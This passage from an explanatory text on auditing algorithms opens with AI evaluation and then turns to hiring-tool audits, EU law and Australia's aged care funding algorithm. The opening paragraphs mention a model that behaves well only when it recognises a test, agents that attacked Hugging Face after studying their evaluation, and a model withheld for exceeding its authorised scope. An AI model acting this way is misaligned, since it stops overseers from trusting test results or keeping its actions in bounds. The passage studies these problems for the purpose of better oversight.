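A model that can tell when it is being tested might follow the rules only during the test. Invented prompts are easier to recognise as tests because they tend to be tidier and more dramatic than real ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have paid close attention to how their evaluation worked, so developers cannot assume that a capable model will treat a test like any other task.

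Comparing test results with real use can partly check whether the tests reflect how a model normally behaves. If a model flatters users in 1% of test conversations but 6% of anonymised real ones, either the test prompts are unrepresentative or the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Rewriting some real conversations as test prompts would help distinguish between these explanations. The comparison only works once people are using the model, so it cannot protect the first users.

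Developers therefore still have to decide on launches using imperfect tests. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). In April 2025, by contrast, the company released an update that some of its testers had found slightly off.

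One cancelled release does not show how reliable the tests are, because nobody can observe how the model would have behaved in public use. OpenAI could run the tests on older models whose behaviour in public use it already knows, to learn how many good models they would stop. The older models should include the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which useful tests ought to reject.

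## Who audits, and what follows when a mismatch is found

Who carries out an audit affects what it can find and whether anyone has to act on the result. Outsiders could not have tested GPT-6.1 Astra without OpenAI's permission, but they have good reason to worry when a company judges its own work.

### What an auditor can see

An auditor may have access to an algorithm's outputs, its data and code, its objective, and the outcomes for the people it affects. Each supports a different kind of conclusion.

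| Access | What the auditor can establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Which people or posts the algorithm favours | Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm selected angrier political tweets. |
| Data and code | Whether the algorithm works as its developers claim, including for groups they did not check | Lighthouse Reports found that Amsterdam's retrained model put parents at a disadvantage. |
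| Objective | Whether the target variable differs from the intended value | Obermeyer and colleagues traced unequal access to extra care to a target of total costs. |
| Outcomes | Whether the decisions helped anyone | Perdomo and colleagues compared Wisconsin's warning labels with later graduation. |

An organisation's own staff can usually get all four, but their employer can choose their questions and keep the answers private. The public read the Facebook researchers' memos only after a leak. A commissioned auditor sees whatever the contract allows. Researchers and journalists choose their own questions, but often have to work from outputs that volunteers collect. A public body such as an ombudsman may be able to demand documents by law, though it may not have the expertise to judge a medical score.

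Who controls an audit matters more than who pays for it. An auditor paid by the organisation can still do a good job if she draws the sample herself, gets the records directly and may publish whatever she finds. An unpaid auditor who must rely on the organisation's summary of its data can establish very little.

### Checking a fairness rule or questioning it

pymetrics, a US company, sold employers a set of computer games for screening job applicants. A client's successful employees played the games first, and pymetrics trained a model to recommend applicants who played like them. The company promised that its models would meet the four-fifths rule, a guideline of US regulators under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. If a model recommends 50% of men, for example, it should recommend at least 40% of women.

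*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports an audit of this promise. Researchers from Northeastern University examined pymetrics' code and data and concluded that the software applied the rule correctly. pymetrics paid for the audit and some of its employees co-authored the paper, which weakens the case that the audit was independent. But without the company's cooperation, the researchers would not have seen the code.

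The audit accepted the four-fifths rule and did not test whether people who play like current employees do the job well. If a client's managers had mostly promoted people like themselves, the model could learn to recommend more such people while still selecting men and women at similar rates. Passing the rule doesn't show that a model picks good workers, because random selection would also pass, though it could fail by chance in small samples.

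A broader audit would examine who chose "plays like our successful employees" as the target, which alternatives they rejected, and what evidence connects the target with good work. If an audit leaves these questions out, an employer can present a pass on one narrow test as proof that its hiring is fair, which critics call audit-washing. Goodman and Trehu (2022) warn in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* that audits can give false assurance if nobody has settled who conducts them, what they cover and which standards apply.

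That warning also supports the best argument for a fixed criterion. Two auditors who apply the four-fifths rule to the same records should get the same answer, so a regulator can compare a hundred employers. If auditors instead judge for themselves whether an objective is good, a company can look for one who shares its opinions.

Regulators could get most of both benefits by standardising the questions an audit must answer without prescribing the answers. They could require every audit report to name the target variable, the person who approved it, the alternatives that person considered, and the best evidence that the target tracks the intended value. Readers could then easily see which companies had no such evidence, though they might disagree about whether the other companies' evidence was good enough.

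### What the law requires

New York City has required a narrow audit of some hiring and promotion tools under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023. Employers who use an automated tool to replace or substantially assist human judgement in these decisions must have had it independently audited within the past year. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest group's rate. Employers must publish these ratios and tell applicants about the tool, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

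The law does not cover the tool's objective or its error rates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 40 in each group could do it well. A tool selects 30 men, 25 of them capable, and 30 women, 10 of them capable. The published ratio of selection rates is 1, but a capable man has a 62.5% chance of selection and a capable woman 25%.

Few employers seem to publish even this much. Student investigators checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools assist judgement enough for it to apply, and outsiders can't check. New York's State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's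 auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society every year, including risks from the design of their recommendation algorithms. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they have met their duties under the Act. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services in the previous year, and the platform must provide the data the auditor needs. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to explain what it will do about each recommendation or why it will not follow it. The Act doesn't specify what a feed should maximise, so the audit addresses the algorithm's objective only indirectly. For example, an auditor can criticise a platform for failing to assess the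 risks of promoting posts that get replies.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating the objective itself. Developers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and public benefits, must document what the system is designed to optimise for and monitor its performance throughout its life. Before first using such a system, public bodies and some companies must assess its effects on people's fundamental rights, including who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if harm occurs. These documents go mainly to regulators. A developer could also accurately record that its system predicts costs without having to show that cost is a good measure of need.

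These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Act's definition of AI is also meant to exclude systems that only follow rules written by people. This could leave out some algorithms that greatly affect the people they score, including one like Australia's.

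### Australia's aged care algorithm

Australia's Support at Home programme, which began in November 2025, pays for services such as cleaning and food preparation, partly so that older people can avoid moving into residential care. An assessor interviews each applicant and records the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm turns the answers into a funding level, and another sets the applicant's priority in the queue. *Aged care single assessment system*, a page from the national audit office (ANAO), describes the first algorithm as rules-based.

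Australian aged care has eight funding levels, worth about A$10,700 to A$78,100 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. A result one level too low can cost a person A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year.

Assessors cannot correct such a result. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) include the instructions it prepared for the eve of the launch. Assessors could override the algorithm to recommend end-of-life care, short-term rehabilitation or a place in a care home, but not to move someone from level 3 to level 4. The department wanted consistent and equitable results. That is a reasonable aim, because two people with the same needs should not get different help because one had a more generous assessor, but consistent results can still give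 both people too little help.

To know whether the levels are right, the department would need evidence that the algorithm predicts how much care people need. The article in Hindustan Times describes the best way to get this evidence, which is for researchers to assess many people, find out what care they need, and then check whether the services they receive lead to good results. There is no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts used people's assessment answers to estimate how much support they would need, and the designers used those estimates.

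Expert estimates are a common stand-in when nobody has measured outcomes, and they may be quite good. The article argues that the tool's 11 separate tests each have an error rate, and that these errors compound. Whether they do depends on the algorithm's rules. If it adds up many scores, independent errors will partly cancel out. If a single low score on a memory test prevents an applicant from reaching the higher levels, one error on that test can wrongly exclude them.

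The department had commissioned the consultancy Taylor Fry to check its data from a three-month trial that began in April 2023, in which assessors used the tool 22,002 times. Fewer than 3% of participants took the tests for incontinence or depression, probably because few met the criteria. At most 660 people took each test, or about 80 for each funding level if they were evenly spread. Many assessors also skipped the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them.

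Taylor Fry assessed whether the data was fit for building a classification system that would run alongside human funding decisions. It did not review the model, and its scope excluded whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker. It also advised that a system meant to set funding should first run for a period without affecting anyone's money. Two years later, the department still cited the 22,000 assessments when it told assessors they could not change the levels.

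### The Ombudsman's report

Complaints soon reached the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates how federal departments treat people. In April 2026, HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) objected that he was examining the complaints but not the algorithm. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) welcomed his investigation and called for human oversight, transparency and a way to have decisions reviewed.

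The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he found that the department had run the system unreasonably and had not adequately explained how it turns answers into results. The department had also failed to carry out two recommendations from the inquiry into Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that miscalculated people's welfare debts. One was to publish the rules behind automated decisions and give people a way to challenge them, and the other was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions.

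The department replied that it had drawn on the 2023 trial and on more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25. Anderson answered that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which summarises a report in The Guardian, adds that government information had given the impression that this work concerned the current version. Anderson found no meaningful consultation on that version. The department had also not checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications.

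HelloCare's objection in April was partly right. The investigation covered the law, the consultation, the published information and the supervision of assessors, but not whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports that Anderson called for an independent clinical evaluation to answer those questions. It also describes a complaint from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months. A case like hers is a good reason to investigate but cannot show how common such results are.

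Each auditor had only part of the access needed to answer the question. Taylor Fry had the trial data but did not review the model. Anderson could examine the department's conduct but did not test the results, and outside experts had to rely on what the department published. The department released information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but Anderson could not yet tell whether experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

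Anderson made ten recommendations, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. The most important was to change the law so that the officials who approve assessments could replace a result that was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional cases in January 2027 and has ordered an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of that year. Ministers acknowledged that the system "isn't always getting it right".

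Parliament has gone further than the department. HelloCare (2026) reported in June that the opposition's aged care spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, had already introduced a bill to restore assessors' discretion and make the department explain how the tool was used. A Senate committee has since made 19 recommendations in an interim report, including an immediate change in the law to allow overrides, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

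### Finding the link that failed

The department and its critics disagree about the cause of the bad results. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department blamed assessors for entering poor information, while the independent MP Monique Ryan said this missed the point. An evaluator could test both explanations with the same sample of cases.

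Suppose she draws 400 recent assessments at random. One clinician reads only the recorded answers and chooses a funding level. A second clinician visits the person and does the same. Neither knows the algorithm's result. The invented numbers below show how the evaluator could separate the causes:

| Result | People | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Both clinicians agree with the algorithm | 300 | None |
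| The reader agrees with the algorithm, but the visitor does not | 60 | The answers were wrong, or the form did not ask about something important. |
| The clinicians agree with each other, but not with the algorithm | 30 | The algorithm's rules |
| Any other pattern | 10 | Unclear |

Here the department would be right that most errors come from the recorded information. But the rules would also be wrong for 7.5% of people, and better training for assessors would not help them. The evaluator should also send a third clinician to some of the homes. If two visiting clinicians often disagree about the same person, some of the apparent errors are only differences of opinion.

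She should be more careful with records of the services people receive. Someone at level 3 can buy only as much help as level 3 pays for, so an algorithm that gave everyone too little funding would still seem to predict their use of services well. Falls, hospital admissions and moves into residential care are better evidence, because the funding level does not cap them.

The ban on overrides makes a cut-off comparison like the one in Wisconsin easier. If the algorithm assigns levels by cut-offs on a score, comparing people just above and just below a cut-off could show whether thousands of dollars in extra funding reduce hospital admissions. Assessors may still have learned to adjust their answers to raise people's scores above a cut-off, so the evaluator should first check whether unusually many scores fall just above it.

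Once the evaluator knows which link failed, the department can choose a fix. It should start with the target, because later changes cannot make up for a bad one. If the algorithm reproduces the experts' estimates but those estimates do not match the care people need, the department should replace them with measured need. Changing the target removed most of the measured bias in the US health care study.

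If the target is right, the weights may be causing the mismatch. Suppose people with dementia score 10 points too low because the algorithm gives too little weight to the risk of wandering. The department could correct that weight or lower every cut-off by 10 points. Lowering the cut-offs would put people with dementia at the right level, but would also raise many others who were already at the right level. Moving the cut-offs makes sense if the scores are right and the cut-offs are in the wrong places.

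Some failures have nothing to do with the algorithm. Head Topics reports that more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of support on 30 June 2026. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, said the government had not spent all the money it had set aside because providers lacked capacity. If he is right, those people would wait just as long even if the algorithm set their funding levels perfectly.

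### Overrides, suspension and withdrawal

Finding and repairing a fault can take a year or more, and some of the people an algorithm assesses are too frail to wait. The organisation therefore has to decide how to protect them in the meantime.

Allowing overrides is the mildest option, but it doesn't always reduce errors. Suppose the algorithm gives 100 of every 1,000 people too little support and the other 900 the right amount. If assessors correct 80 of the 100 errors and wrongly raise support for 45 of the 900, the number of wrong results falls from 100 to 65. If they wrongly raise it for 135, the number rises to 155. Doctors in the US health care study corrected the scores only slightly, and Amsterdam's caseworkers had biases of their own, so assessors won't necessarily do well.

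The department could find out by letting assessors propose a different level with a written reason, and having a second clinician check a random sample of the changes. The records would also help the department correct the algorithm. If assessors in different regions keep raising the level for people with the same illness, the algorithm probably underestimates that illness.

These safeguards resolve most of the department's worry about consistency, but not about cost. The 45 people whom assessors wrongly raised by one level would cost between about A$240,000 and A$900,000 a year. The 20 people still at too low a level, and the 100 who were at too low a level before, also lose out, but their losses do not appear in the department's budget.

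The planned review route is narrower than an override, because the department judges complaints about its own system and an assessor cannot correct an error on the spot. Anderson doubted that the earlier version the government announced in July would be enough. However, a central review allows a single team to treat similar cases alike. It would work better with a deadline of a few days for urgent cases and someone from outside the department on the team.

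Suspension is the right choice when an algorithm is causing serious harm, people cannot get errors corrected in time, and the organisation has a fallback that is probably safer. It can apply to only part of a system. The department could let clinicians set the level for people with progressive neurological diseases, for example, while the algorithm still handles everyone else. Suspending the algorithm for all applicants could lengthen the wait for assessment, which already averaged 53.5 days in October 2025, according to the ANAO.

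An organisation should withdraw an algorithm if no available target measures what it wants, if repeated repairs have failed, or if the algorithm does no better than the method it replaced. Amsterdam withdrew Smart Check for the last reason. A department that has spent years on a system will find it hard to withdraw it, so someone else should have the power to do so. Australia's Ombudsman can only recommend changes, which leaves the decision with the department, its ministers and Parliament.

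### Changing the stated value

An organisation can also remove a mismatch on paper by changing what it says it wanted. Suppose the council's phone survey for January finds that 30 of the 200 households waited more than 24 hours for heating, about twice as many as its standard allows, but only 12 waited more than 36 hours. If the council changes the standard to 36 hours, the same ranking passes without any household getting heating sooner.

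More often, an organisation puts more emphasis on whichever of its aims it has achieved. Support at Home was supposed to help people stay at home and to treat them consistently. The algorithm can achieve consistency by design, but nobody has shown that it helps people stay at home. The department's instructions mentioned consistency before the launch, so the department did not invent it later as an excuse. But if the independent review measures only whether similar people get similar levels, the system could pass without anyone learning whether those levels are enough.

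Sometimes the results are a good reason to change the standard. When the judges in *SpecEval* failed language models for explaining CPR, the sensible fix was to rewrite OpenAI's rule rather than change the models' behaviour. OpenAI's purpose of preventing harm would stay the same.

Results can also change the purpose itself. While phoning households, the council's staff might discover that healthy families left without heating for four days had been burning charcoal indoors, which can kill. The panel had treated these families' wait as mainly a matter of comfort, and would then be right to give them more priority.

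To tell good reasons from excuses, the panel can ask whether it would have accepted the same reason before it saw the results. It would have accepted the danger of charcoal at once, but not "we keep missing the 24-hour limit". It might also have accepted a doctor's evidence that 36 hours without heating does no harm.

The panel that set the original standard, including its tenant members, should decide any change to it, because managers who are judged on the result have an interest in a looser standard. The council should report January's result against the old limit, publish the reason for the change and apply the new limit only from February. For the rest of the winter, it can publish results under both limits.
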